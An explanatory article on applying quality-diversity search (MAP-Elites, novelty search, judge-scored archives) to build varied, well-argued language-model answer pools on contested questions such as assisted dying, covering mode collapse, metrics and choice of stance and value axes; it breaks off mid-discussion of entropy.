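# Quality-diversity search for varied, high-quality answers to open questions

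## What the method is for and the terms it uses

Quality-diversity search (QD search) is a family of methods for finding many good solutions to one problem that differ in chosen features, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for a single best solution. Much of the early work dealt with simulated robots, but since 2022 researchers have also applied the search to text, with language models writing and rating the candidates. It could be used to collect varied, well-made answers to a question on which people reasonably disagree.

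A *contested question* is one on which informed people disagree because they weigh values differently, so that more than one answer is acceptable. "Should assisted dying be legal?" is an example. In August 2026 Ipsos (2026) found that 68% of British adults would let a doctor prescribe life-ending medication to a terminally ill patient under set conditions. In the same poll, 34% wanted legalisation only alongside more money for palliative care, and 30% wanted it even without the money. LBC's *Third of public back assisted dying Bill* reported that another 10% opposed legalisation but wanted the extra funding anyway, and 7% opposed legalisation even if the funding came. The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying* reported that MPs rejected a bill for England and Wales on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. Opponents feared pressure on vulnerable people, while supporters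 called the result a setback for the dying. Two people can agree on every fact about the bill and still disagree about whether to pass it, because one cares most about control over one's own death and the other about frail patients who might feel like a burden.

A developer who trains a model on such questions has good reason to want a *response pool*, a set of answers to one question collected for training or for people to compare. Much training data consists of people's choices between two answers. If both answers favour legalisation with safeguards, a reader who opposes legalisation can only choose the better-written one, and the data won't record the disagreement. Example answers for a model to imitate have the same weakness if they all lean one way. Variety alone is not enough, because an essay that misstates who would have qualified under the bill is a bad answer whichever side it takes.

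### How a model produces an answer, and why its answers narrow

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. *Temperature*, written T, adjusts the probabilities before each draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 2, odds of nine to one between two tokens shrink to three to one. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches one. Another common setting, *top-p*, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least p.

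Raising the temperature is a simple but poor way to get variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found that a few acceptable tokens hold most of the probability, while the other acceptable tokens are in a long tail mixed with unusable ones. A higher temperature moves probability into that tail, so the output becomes nonsense before it becomes varied enough, and the losses compound with each token. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

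Part of the narrowness comes from training. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text from a huge corpus. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and then push the language model towards answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the solution that RLHF and DPO both aim at:

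$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β grows as the penalty weakens. The exponential suppresses minority views. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an essay for legalisation and 40% an essay against, and the base model produces each equally often. A standard reward model represents that split as a reward gap of ln(60/40), about 0.41. The tuned model reproduces the 60–40 split at β = 1, but at β = 10 the ratio becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the essay against legalisation appears less than 2% of the time.

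Dierking and colleagues also tested the effect of such pressure by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on multiple-choice questions to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions early in the first pass through the data, which the researchers call default collapse. With more training, the models also developed steerability loss, meaning that instructions to answer from the other side gradually stopped working. In most of these failures, the model also could not identify which of two answers expressed the requested side.

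Steerability loss is the more serious of these effects for a search that gets its answers by prompting. A model with a collapsed default may still write a good case against assisted dying on request, but a model that has lost steerability may not, and it would probably misclassify such a case written by someone else. The training signal in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, so they don't show how strongly these effects occur in ordinary commercial models.

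### How strong the evidence for sameness is

*Mode collapse* is a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer each time, even when many good answers exist. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 language models, credits the writer Janus with the earliest account of it in models tuned by RLHF. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a training method to counter it, reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, named only about 18 different shades when asked 100 times for a shade of blue.

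The clearest sign that post-training contributes to the loss of variety comes from Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on stories beginning "Once upon a time". A *judge*, meaning a language model prompted to classify or rate text, labelled each story on eight attributes such as genre and location. The variety of labels rose with size among base models but fell with size among instruction-tuned ones, so the larger models lost more variety in post-training.

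Most later work argues with *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which gathered about 26,000 open-ended queries that real users had typed into a chatbot. The study put 100 of these queries to more than 70 models and reports results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. To compare two answers, the study turned each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and computed the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

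Within one model, the average similarity among the 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was highest between DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, which come from different companies. Two Qwen models returned the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. Asking several companies' models is therefore likely to produce less variety than a developer might expect from the number of models.

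These similarity figures need a point of comparison, and the original one was loose. Randomly paired answers score 0.1 to 0.2, but they mostly answer different queries, and any two texts on the same topic will score higher. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The median similarity of those pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains, though much less than the raw scores alone would suggest. It persists in newer models, with similarity within a model averaging 0.805 across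 15 models, most of them more recent.

Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the best-known picture from the study. Jiang and colleagues had described answers to a request for a metaphor about time as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 answers supplied by the original team and found the river in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, with many other images appearing rarely. This is more promising for a search than two tight clusters would be, because rare answers do occur and a search procedure can keep them when they appear.

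Writing metaphors is very different from answering a contested question such as whether to allow assisted dying, and neither team had human answers to compare with. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model answers to contested questions. The human answers are 1,039 essays by invited writers, from 195 debates in a *New York Times* opinion series. The model answers are responses to the same questions from GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax models. Among the human essays, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, meaning that no other human essay in the same debate made substantially the same one. For the models, the figure was 3.4%.

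This comparison probably overstates the gap somewhat. An editor who assembles a debate has reason to invite people who disagree, which raises the human figure, and Kim and colleagues used one representative argument per model, which hides any rarer ones the model produced. But the gap was also wide in longer essays from *Boston Review* forums, 78.6% against 18.4%, and a difference that large is hard to explain by the set-up alone. The gap is the most direct evidence that models' default answers to contested questions are too alike to make a useful pool.

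### Varied wording, varied viewpoints and balanced answers

A pool of answers can look varied even if they all express the same opinion. For example, two essays may both support legalising assisted dying because people should control their own deaths, but one opens with a hospital visit and the other with a statistic. Automatic measures can easily count such differences in wording as differences in viewpoint. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one embedding-based measure of spread across the pooled answers more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

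Viewpoint has at least two parts, the side an answer takes and the reasons it gives. Kim and colleagues found that models could balance the sides and still miss many of the reasons. On yes-or-no debates, 56.1% of the models' ordinary essays supported the proposition, against 49.7% of human essays. When the models were asked for a diverse set, their share fell to 49.6%, yet a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct main arguments that the human writers had made. On assisted dying, for example, a pool split evenly between for and against could lack the religious objection, or the argument that poor palliative care makes the choice less than free. This is a reason to spread answers over the values they emphasise as well as over stance.

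A third case is the single answer that lists several viewpoints, such as an essay that gives both sides and leaves the reader to decide. Writers on pluralism in AI treat this as a goal of its own, and it may be the best reply for many users. In a response pool, however, it counts as one answer with a neutral stance, and fifty such essays add no more variety than one. Such answers can also inflate measured diversity. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own set of 750 time metaphors, 132 answers listed several images. The full set was as diverse as one with 6.23 equally common images, but the figure fell to 1.86 among answers that gave a single metaphor.

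### The search and its vocabulary

In its common form, QD search requires the designer to say in advance which differences between answers count. Each kind of difference is an *axis*. For assisted dying, the axes might be stance (for, only under conditions, against), the value emphasised (personal choice, relief of suffering, protection of vulnerable people, sanctity of life) and tone (plain or personal). That gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations, each of which is a *cell* in a grid called the *archive*. In the formal version set out in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), one function maps each solution to a *descriptor*, its position on all the axes, and another gives it a *quality score*, which the technical literature calls fitness. For text, a judge can supply both the descriptor and the quality score.

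The best answer found so far for a cell is its *elite*. The search makes new answers from old ones, a step called *mutation*. A new answer enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it is better than the current elite. An outstanding essay for legalisation therefore never displaces a decent one against it, because they are in different cells. This distinguishes the method from picking the highest-scoring answers out of a large batch.

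Researchers usually report a search's coverage and its QD score. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold an answer, so filling 18 of 24 cells gives 75% coverage. The *QD score* is the sum of the elites' quality scores. Because it combines breadth and quality, 18 elites at 0.7 and 14 elites at 0.9 both score 12.6, even though the second archive has four fewer filled cells. For a contested question, a missing cell may be a missing point of view, so coverage is worth checking separately.

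The method comes from evolutionary computation, which improves candidates by repeated variation and selection. In novelty search, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley rewarded candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones rather than for progress towards a goal. In 2011 they added competition on quality among candidates that behave alike. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published MAP-Elites, the grid version, in 2015. These methods needed explicit formulas for quality and position, which are easy to write for a robot's height but very hard for a story's mood. In 2022 Lehman and colleagues used a language model to produce the variation by editing Python programs that design walking robots. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), by Herbie Bradley, Andrew Dai and colleagues including Lehman, Stanley and Clune, then used language models instead of formulas to judge both a text's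 quality and its position in the archive.

That work also contains the closest published test to the use discussed here. One of its tasks was to write opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods, with a single axis running from negative to positive sentiment. Bradley and colleagues ran the search five times, for 2,000 steps each, and compared it with four simpler methods. Across their writing tasks, the search covered more of the grid with high-quality texts than the other methods did. Human raters agreed reasonably well with the judges. But sentiment is only a rough stand-in for viewpoint. An essay that praises plant-based food for health could land in the same cell as one that praises it for sparing animals.

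Among more recent projects, *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to build problems with checkable answers for training a language model, and *QD-Rec* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to recommendations. No published experiment appears to have filled an archive across stance, values and tone for a contested question, so that design remains a proposal. The studies of mode collapse give a reason to try it, but the evidence that it would work comes from opinions varied along one axis, stories and other tasks where readers have much less at stake.

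## How an archive of answers is filled, step by step

In an archive, each answer competes only with other answers in the same cell. For an answer x, f(x) is its quality score and d(x) is its descriptor. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which uses QD search to test the safety of language models, defines the aim as finding, for each cell z, the highest-quality answer that belongs in z.

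$$x^{*}_{z} \;=\; \underset{x\,:\,d(x)=z}{\arg\max}\; f(x)$$

If we now take the two tones to be analytic and compassionate, the 24-cell grid for assisted dying gives us 24 such problems. Nobody can solve any of them exactly, because there are far too many possible essays to check.

The usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, works on all the cells at once. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain that it can't pick a cell and search for the best solution there because the function d maps solutions to cells, but not cells to solutions. For example, an engineer has to build or simulate a robot before knowing which cell it belongs in. They add that if designers could search the cells directly, they could use exhaustive search instead of MAP-Elites.

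This remark matters more for text than it did for robots. A developer can ask a language model for a compassionate essay that supports legalisation with conditions, and will often get one, so twenty-four prompts might fill most of the grid straight away. But a prompt can't guarantee that the reply belongs in the requested cell, or that it is the best essay of its kind. The search has to solve both problems to be worth running.

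### The loop, line by line

In outline, the algorithm is short:

```
archive ← empty grid
repeat N times:
    if fewer than G answers exist so far:
        x ← a first answer to the question
    else:
        parent ← the elite of a randomly chosen filled cell
        x ← a new answer made from parent
    z ← d(x)
    q ← f(x)
    if archive[z] is empty, or q > quality of archive[z]:
        archive[z] ← x, with its quality q
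return archive
```

The budget, N, is the number of answers the developer can generate and score. The first G answers have no parent and serve only as starting points for the search. To generate these, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* prompted its model with three hand-picked examples, which for the opinion task were a positive, a neutral and a negative text.

Every later answer has a parent, chosen at random with each filled cell equally likely, so a weak elite becomes a parent as often as a strong one. This is deliberate, because a search that favored strong parents would use most of its budget on whichever viewpoint the judge already rates highly. In the mutation step, the model is given the parent in its prompt and writes a related answer.

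Finding z and q takes two calls to a judge, one to classify the answer and one to rate it. The answer is then compared only with the current elite of its cell, and the loser is permanently discarded. If the judge misclassifies the answer, it is compared with the elite of the wrong cell.

The archive needs a rule for when a new answer ties with the stored one. The condition in Mouret and Clune's pseudocode replaces the stored answer only if the new one is strictly better, but the comment beside that line would also allow replacement by one that scores the same. This hardly matters when the score is a robot's speed, measured to many decimal places, but ties will be common when a judge gives whole marks out of ten. The strict rule keeps the older answer, while the looser one lets equally good answers keep replacing one another.

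The loop can also stop when it reaches a time limit, a target share of filled cells or a target average quality, as Mouret and Clune mention.

Some versions for text choose the target cell before generating an answer. *DéjàQ* picks a category whose cell is performing poorly, takes a high-scoring parent from elsewhere and asks the model to rewrite it to fit that category. Samvelyan and colleagues also draw the target cell in advance, favouring low-quality cells, and file the result there without classifying it. One reason they give is that classifiers are inaccurate. Without classification, however, nothing checks whether an essay in an "against" cell opposes legalisation. Language models tend towards balance on contested questions, so a request for opposition could easily produce a survey of both sides.

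### A worked archive on assisted dying

Suppose the first few answers have filled five cells, with made-up scores out of ten:

| | Autonomy | Relief of suffering | Sanctity of life | Protection of the vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | analytic: 8 | compassionate: 7 | | |
| Conditional | | | | analytic: 7 |
| Against | | | compassionate: 5 | analytic: 6 |

Coverage is 5/24, or 21%. The QD score is 6 + 7 + 7 + 5 + 8 = 33, because *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) defines the measure so that an empty cell counts as zero.

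The next parent is the conditional essay about protecting vulnerable people. The model keeps the safeguards but builds the new essay around a patient whose pain no drug controls. The judge classifies it as conditional, relief of suffering, compassionate, and gives it a score of 7. That cell is empty, so the new essay goes in, and the parent stays in its own cell. Coverage rises to 6/24, or 25%, and the QD score rises to 40.

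Next the loop picks the compassionate essay for legalisation, which emphasises relief of suffering. The rewrite shifts to autonomy, arguing step by step that a competent adult may refuse treatment and should by the same reasoning be free to ask for help in dying. The judge gives it a score of 9 and places it in the cell (for, autonomy, analytic), where it replaces an elite that scored 8. Coverage stays at 25% and the QD score rises to 41. The improvement came from a parent in another cell, which Mouret and Clune call goal switching and offer as one reason to search all the cells together.

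A third attempt produces a compassionate essay against legalisation on grounds of sanctity of life, scoring 4. The elite in that cell scores only 5, but that is still higher, so the new essay is discarded. The archive stays the same, and the remaining budget falls by one.

Some cells may never fill. Mouret and Clune note that this can happen either because no solution of that kind exists or because the search has missed it. For example, an essay could support legalisation mainly because life is sacred, and some religious supporters argue along related lines, but a model will rarely write one. An empty cell looks the same in both cases, so a developer who finds those cells empty after 2,000 steps needs to ask people who might hold such views before deciding that nobody does.

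### Novelty search, and why quality needs its own contest

Novelty search, the ancestor of these methods, scores an answer only on how far it lies from earlier ones. In the form given by *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), with the notation adapted, the novelty of x is

$$\rho(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(d(x),\, d(\mu_i)\big)$$

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x among the stored answers and the current population. (The original paper prints the sum as starting from zero, which would count one neighbour too many.) An answer enters the permanent store if its novelty exceeds a threshold, and the threshold moves. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, used k = 15. They lowered the threshold by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition, and raised it by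 20% when more than four additions came in the same span. Those settings suit cheap simulations. The opinion-writing runs in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* lasted 2,000 steps, so at one text per step they would have ended before the threshold dropped even once.

The assisted-dying example shows how novelty search can reject a good answer and keep a poor one. Suppose the distance between two answers is the number of axes on which they differ, k is 3, the threshold is 1.5, and the store holds the six answers from just before the essay scoring 9 replaced the one scoring 8. The essay scoring 9 has the same descriptor as a stored answer, and its next two neighbours each differ from it on two axes. Its novelty is therefore (0 + 2 + 2)/3, about 1.33, and novelty search leaves it out. A rambling essay that scores 2 but opposes legalisation on grounds of autonomy, in a compassionate tone,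 has its nearest neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 2, so its novelty is about 1.67. Novelty search stores this essay and does not favour a better version of it.

In one of the first tests of novelty search, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends ran close to the exit. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs because it kept steering robots into the dead ends. Novelty search, which rewarded robots only for finishing somewhere new, succeeded in 39. But Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that novelty search does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one.

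The maze result depends on the descriptor. A robot that keeps finishing in new places must sooner or later finish at the exit. Pugh and colleagues, also using mazes, compared this descriptor, the robot's final position, with the compass direction it mostly faced during each fifth of the run, which has little to do with reaching the exit. On the two harder mazes, every method driven by direction alone found the exit less reliably than a plain search for the exit did. Stance, value and tone are much more like compass direction than final position, because essays can cover every available stance and all be badly argued.

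In the easiest maze, novelty search driven by direction had one of the lowest QD scores of the fifteen methods tested. Diversity was measured by direction for every method. The same search had one of the highest scores when it included local competition, which also gives a robot credit for the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that it outperforms.

Local competition has a weakness that fixed cells avoid. When each essay competes with its 15 or 20 nearest neighbours but the store holds only six essays, every essay competes with every other, and one against legalisation can lose to one in favour. Mouret and Clune make the general objection that early in a run, the nearest neighbours may not be near. In MAP-Elites, the range of answers an essay competes with stays the same throughout the run.

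### Why not keep the hundred best answers?

A simpler plan is to generate many answers and keep those with the highest scores. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* included a version of this plan among its comparison methods. That version kept a pool of up to 100 texts, drew examples for each new prompt from the pool, and dropped the lowest-scoring text when the pool overflowed. Like the archive, it used mutation and a judge. But once the pool was full, a new answer had to outscore the weakest text in it, whatever that text was about, rather than the elite of its own cell.

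A judge might give competent essays for legalisation an 8 and competent essays against it a 6. Once the pool contains a hundred essays scoring 7 or more, no essay against legalisation can survive in it. Later prompts then contain no opposing example, so the model is less likely to write one. The archive, by contrast, keeps its opposing essay at 6 and continues to use it as a parent. The judge's bias still distorts comparisons of scores across stances, but it doesn't determine which stances remain.

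The two plans should be compared on the same grid, because adding up every essay's score rewards repetition. A hundred essays at 8 total 800, against 41 for the small archive above. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) warns that a QD score computed without a grid can favour clusters of solutions in high-scoring regions, so it projects every method's output onto a common grid before scoring. If all hundred essays defend legalisation on grounds of autonomy, half in each tone, they fill two of the 24 cells and have a QD score of 16.

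A developer could also generate a large batch without a loop, classify everything afterwards and keep the best answer per cell. This is a stronger alternative than the pool because it doesn't discard an answer just for getting a low score from the judge. Mouret and Clune gave the methods they compared with MAP-Elites this same advantage by recording every candidate and keeping the best in each cell. In a test with small neural networks, MAP-Elites still did better on both coverage and quality, with random sampling second on coverage. They suggest that random candidates cluster in the middle of the map, while mutation can move outwards from cells already filled. The same could hold for essays if the model produces unusual combinations more often when it starts from a neighbouring one, but it may not if a plain instruction produces them just as easily.

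### What coverage and QD score leave out

Coverage counts a cell as filled however bad its occupant is. In the easiest maze of Pugh and colleagues, most of the 20 MAP-Elites runs driven by direction had QD scores between 950,000 and 1,000,000, out of a possible 1,024,000. Three runs scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 (41% of the maximum), although each had filled all 1,024 cells. Many of those cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end. This spread also shows that a single run can mislead, though it is tempting to rely on one when generating text is expensive.

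Both measures depend on how finely the designer divides the grid. If the tone axis is removed from the assisted-dying example, the six elites still occupy six different cells, but now out of 12, so coverage doubles to 50% even though the essays are the same. Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022), in *A Discretization-free Metric for Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms*, point out that neither measure can be used to compare grids of different resolution. They also note that the QD score assumes a minimum quality of zero. Raw log-probabilities are never positive, so if a developer uses them as quality scores, filling an empty cell can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. A scale from one to ten has a milder version of the problem, because filling a cell with even the worst answer adds a point.

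Their alternative assumes that each user wants a particular descriptor. It draws many such requests at random and, for each one, finds the stored solution with the highest value, meaning its quality minus a penalty for its distance from the request. This works well for a robot's height but can go wrong for opinions. For example, a user might request a conditional, autonomy-based, analytic essay. With quality rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the essay for legalisation scoring 9 is worth 0.9 − 0.5 × ⅓, or about 0.73, since it differs from the request on one axis of three. The conditional essay about protecting the vulnerable also differs on one axis, but is worth only about 0.53. The user therefore gets an unconditional position, because the distance measure treats a change of stance as no larger than a change of emphasis.

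Near-duplicates in adjacent cells are a more serious problem for a response pool. Suppose the loop takes the essay that scored 9 and changes only its opening paragraph, to describe a dying woman and her daughter. The judge classifies the result as compassionate and again gives it 9. Coverage rises from 25% to 29% and the QD score from 41 to 50, a bigger gain than any other step in the example produced, even though only one paragraph is new.

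A grid-free count of distinct solutions can expose this. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports the Vendi Score alongside coverage. The calculation starts from a table of similarities between every pair of solutions, divides it by the number of solutions n, and takes the eigenvalues λ of the result:

$$\mathrm{VS} \;=\; \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

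Six wholly unrelated essays score 6. Adding an exact copy of one of them lowers the score to about 5.7, because one kind of essay is now twice as common as each of the others. The QD score, by contrast, would rise if the copy landed in an empty cell. But the drop to 5.7 depends on how similarity is measured. That paper computes similarity from descriptors, and the judge has given the copy and the original different descriptors, so a developer would have to compare the texts themselves to catch the copy, for instance through embeddings.

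The same limit applies to a more ambitious replacement for the QD score. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, do away with cells and give a set of solutions the value

$$\sum_{i} f_i \;-\; \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i - b_j\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

where b is a solution's descriptor and γ sets how far apart two solutions must be to count as different. Two essays scoring 9 with identical descriptors are together worth 9 + 9 − 9, the same as one. If they differ by exactly γ, they are worth about 14.7, and if they are far apart, the full 18. This is a sensible way to discount crowding, and it did well on mathematical and image-generation tasks. But two independently written essays, one analytic and one compassionate, would incur the same deduction as the essay and its lightly edited copy.

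*DéjàQ* filters out copies before considering them for the archive. It measures how many word sequences a new problem shares with its parent and rejects the problem if they overlap too much. This filter would probably have rejected the essay with the new opening. But it compares a candidate only with its parent, so a near-copy of another elite could still enter the archive.

The opposite failure, in which different arguments fall into the same cell, does not show up in either measure. Two essays may both oppose legalisation to protect vulnerable people, one because relatives might press for an early death, the other because patients without good palliative care have no real choice. If both are analytic, they compete for one cell and only one is kept. A grid of 24 cells can hold at most 24 elites, and debates on such questions contain many arguments that share a stance and a value. Pugh and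 colleagues tried a version of MAP-Elites with a second place in every cell, where a candidate that lost to the elite had a 30% chance of staying, to keep lines of descent that might prove useful later. For a contested question, the second place would be more useful if it accepted only an answer whose main argument differed from the elite's.

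## Choosing the axes: stance, values and tone

An archive keeps two answers apart only if they differ on one of its axes, so poorly chosen axes can lose a disagreement however long the search runs. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* includes five single runs on short stories about a spy and a politician, each with a different axis. The axis from "hero spy" to "hero politician" gave the best numbers, with all 20 cells filled and a QD score of 19.6 out of 20. But many of the stories followed only the hero and neglected how the two characters interact, which a writer would naturally care about.

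An archive on assisted dying with stance as its only axis could go wrong in the same way. It might fill with confident arguments for letting dying patients choose it and for protecting frail people from it, but contain no discussion of how a law made for one group would affect the other.

### Stance

The simplest stance axis has two positions, agree and disagree. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, prompted models for opinions on each side of a statement. Human checkers found that over 99% of a sample matched both the statement and the intended side. Models can therefore fill both positions easily, but the axis can't represent someone who would legalise assisted dying only under certain conditions.

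Very different answers end up in the middle of a sliding scale. In the opinion task of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, a judge classified each text as positive or negative, and the probabilities of the two labels set its position. The texts near the middle included one that called plant-based food healthy but not tasty, one that contradicted itself about liking vegetables, and one that declared no opinion. On assisted dying, the middle would include an answer that supports it only with a court's approval, an undecided answer, and a balanced survey of the debate.

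Named categories avoid this problem. In the poetry task from the same work, GPT-4 chose each poem's genre from a list of five, and a judge could choose each answer's stance from a list in the same way. The conditional category may need dividing, because people who attach different conditions could vote differently on the same bill. For example, one person might want legalisation only alongside more money for palliative care, while another might accept it only for patients with weeks to live.

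Other answers reject the question. A hospice doctor might argue that a country which underfunds care for the dying shouldn't be debating assisted dying yet. A judge that can choose only "for", "against" or "conditional" will probably label this "against". A separate category for such answers adds a row to the grid. Evasive answers may also end up there, so the judge should accept only those that give a reason why the question is the wrong one. False or unacceptable answers don't need their own category, because the quality score can exclude them.

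Stance also depends on the exact proposition. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) labels each argument as for or against a stated conclusion. A defence of economic sanctions counts as "con" in this dataset because the conclusion is that sanctions should end. If the proposition is that a particular bill should pass, answers that call the bill too narrow may share a cell with answers that oppose any such law.

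When a question doesn't have two sides, a for-and-against axis can create a disagreement that wasn't there. Part of the Touché data comes from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts that gives moral advice. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had to work out the conclusions themselves, and they reworded a few premises to oppose those conclusions and balance the stances. A designer can instead list the main options as categories, for example when the question is how a family should share the care of an ageing parent. The designer can also drop the stance axis when there is no proposition to support or oppose, as with replies to "I'm struggling with a loss", which may draw on religious faith or stay secular.

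### Values

Designers often borrow a ready-made list of values. Three well-known lists have different origins, and none fits all four values in the assisted-dying grid (autonomy, relief of suffering, sanctity of life and protection of the vulnerable).

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two dimensions from the World Values Survey, which has been conducted around the world for decades. The first runs from traditional and religious beliefs to reason and social change, and the second from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use these dimensions to test data on people's preferences in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, but acknowledge that the two dimensions don't cover all variation in values. On assisted dying, sanctity of life fits the traditional end of the first dimension, and autonomy fits the autonomy end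 of the second. Protection of the vulnerable fits the security end only loosely, since the security at stake is usually someone else's. Relief of suffering doesn't clearly fit either dimension.

Shalom Schwartz derived ten broad motives from a theory of what individuals and groups need to survive and cooperate, then tested them with surveys in 20 countries. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how each motive appears in debates. Self-direction covers autonomy and freedom of choice, which suits the assisted-dying grid well. Relief of suffering, however, could belong to benevolence, which they define as care for close others, or to hedonism, which includes comfort and quality of life. The nearest match for sanctity of life is tradition, but they describe tradition in terms of heritage and customs, which fits poorly for someone who opposes assisted dying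 because they believe killing is wrong everywhere.

Schwartz also arranged his values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) points out that software that detects values in text usually ignores this arrangement and treats each value as a separate label. A designer can use the circle to avoid wasting cells on near-duplicate essays. For example, an essay emphasising tradition will often make nearly the same case as one emphasising conformity, its neighbour on the circle, while self-direction is much further from tradition.

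Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory from anthropology and evolutionary psychology. Its original five foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory has the most natural place for sanctity of life, but Haidt's group did not propose liberty until later, so a grid built on the original five would have no cell for the argument from autonomy.

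More recent lists come from real conversations with AI systems. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 conversations in which Anthropic's Claude had to use judgement and not just report facts. They used a language model to extract the values in Claude's replies, found 3,307, and grouped them into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up over half of all mentions.

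Few of the human frameworks that Huang and colleagues examined include epistemic values, and this omission matters for contested questions. An essay might oppose legalising assisted dying mainly because the evidence from other countries is too uncertain, and none of Schwartz's ten values covers that concern. The lower levels of the taxonomy are also useful because they separate different meanings of a general word. "Autonomy", for example, appears as personal, patient, team and learner autonomy, and an essay on assisted dying could rest on either of the first two.

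The most common values in the taxonomy, helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations) and professionalism (22.9%), are much less useful here. They describe how an assistant behaves rather than why someone might oppose assisted dying. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) sorts the 266 clusters into four categories, based on how values generalise when developers fine-tune a model. This grouping may help predict the effects of training, but it doesn't show which values people weigh against each other on a particular question. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas, cites a warning from earlier research that values drawn from text in this bottom-up way can reproduce the text's cultural and social biases.

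An essay will often express several values from whichever list the designer uses. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, for example, Nair and Wang (2025) used a model to label a short argument for confronting a friend who takes food without asking, and it attached four of a possible 301 values, including personal autonomy and respect for property. They also asked small open models to present 5, 10 or 20 arguments on a question, starting with those that expressed the values the models most preferred. The order of values changed with the number of arguments, so a judge that labels an essay by its leading argument may label long and short versions differently. Keeping all answers to a similar length would reduce this problem.

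AI-written text may be especially hard to label. Li and colleagues compared human debates on 60 topics, from a Chinese collection, with debates on the same topics from GPT-5.4 and four other systems. The AI debates used as many of Schwartz's ten values as the human ones or more, but spread them more evenly within each speech. The study measured this spread with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln P(v)$$

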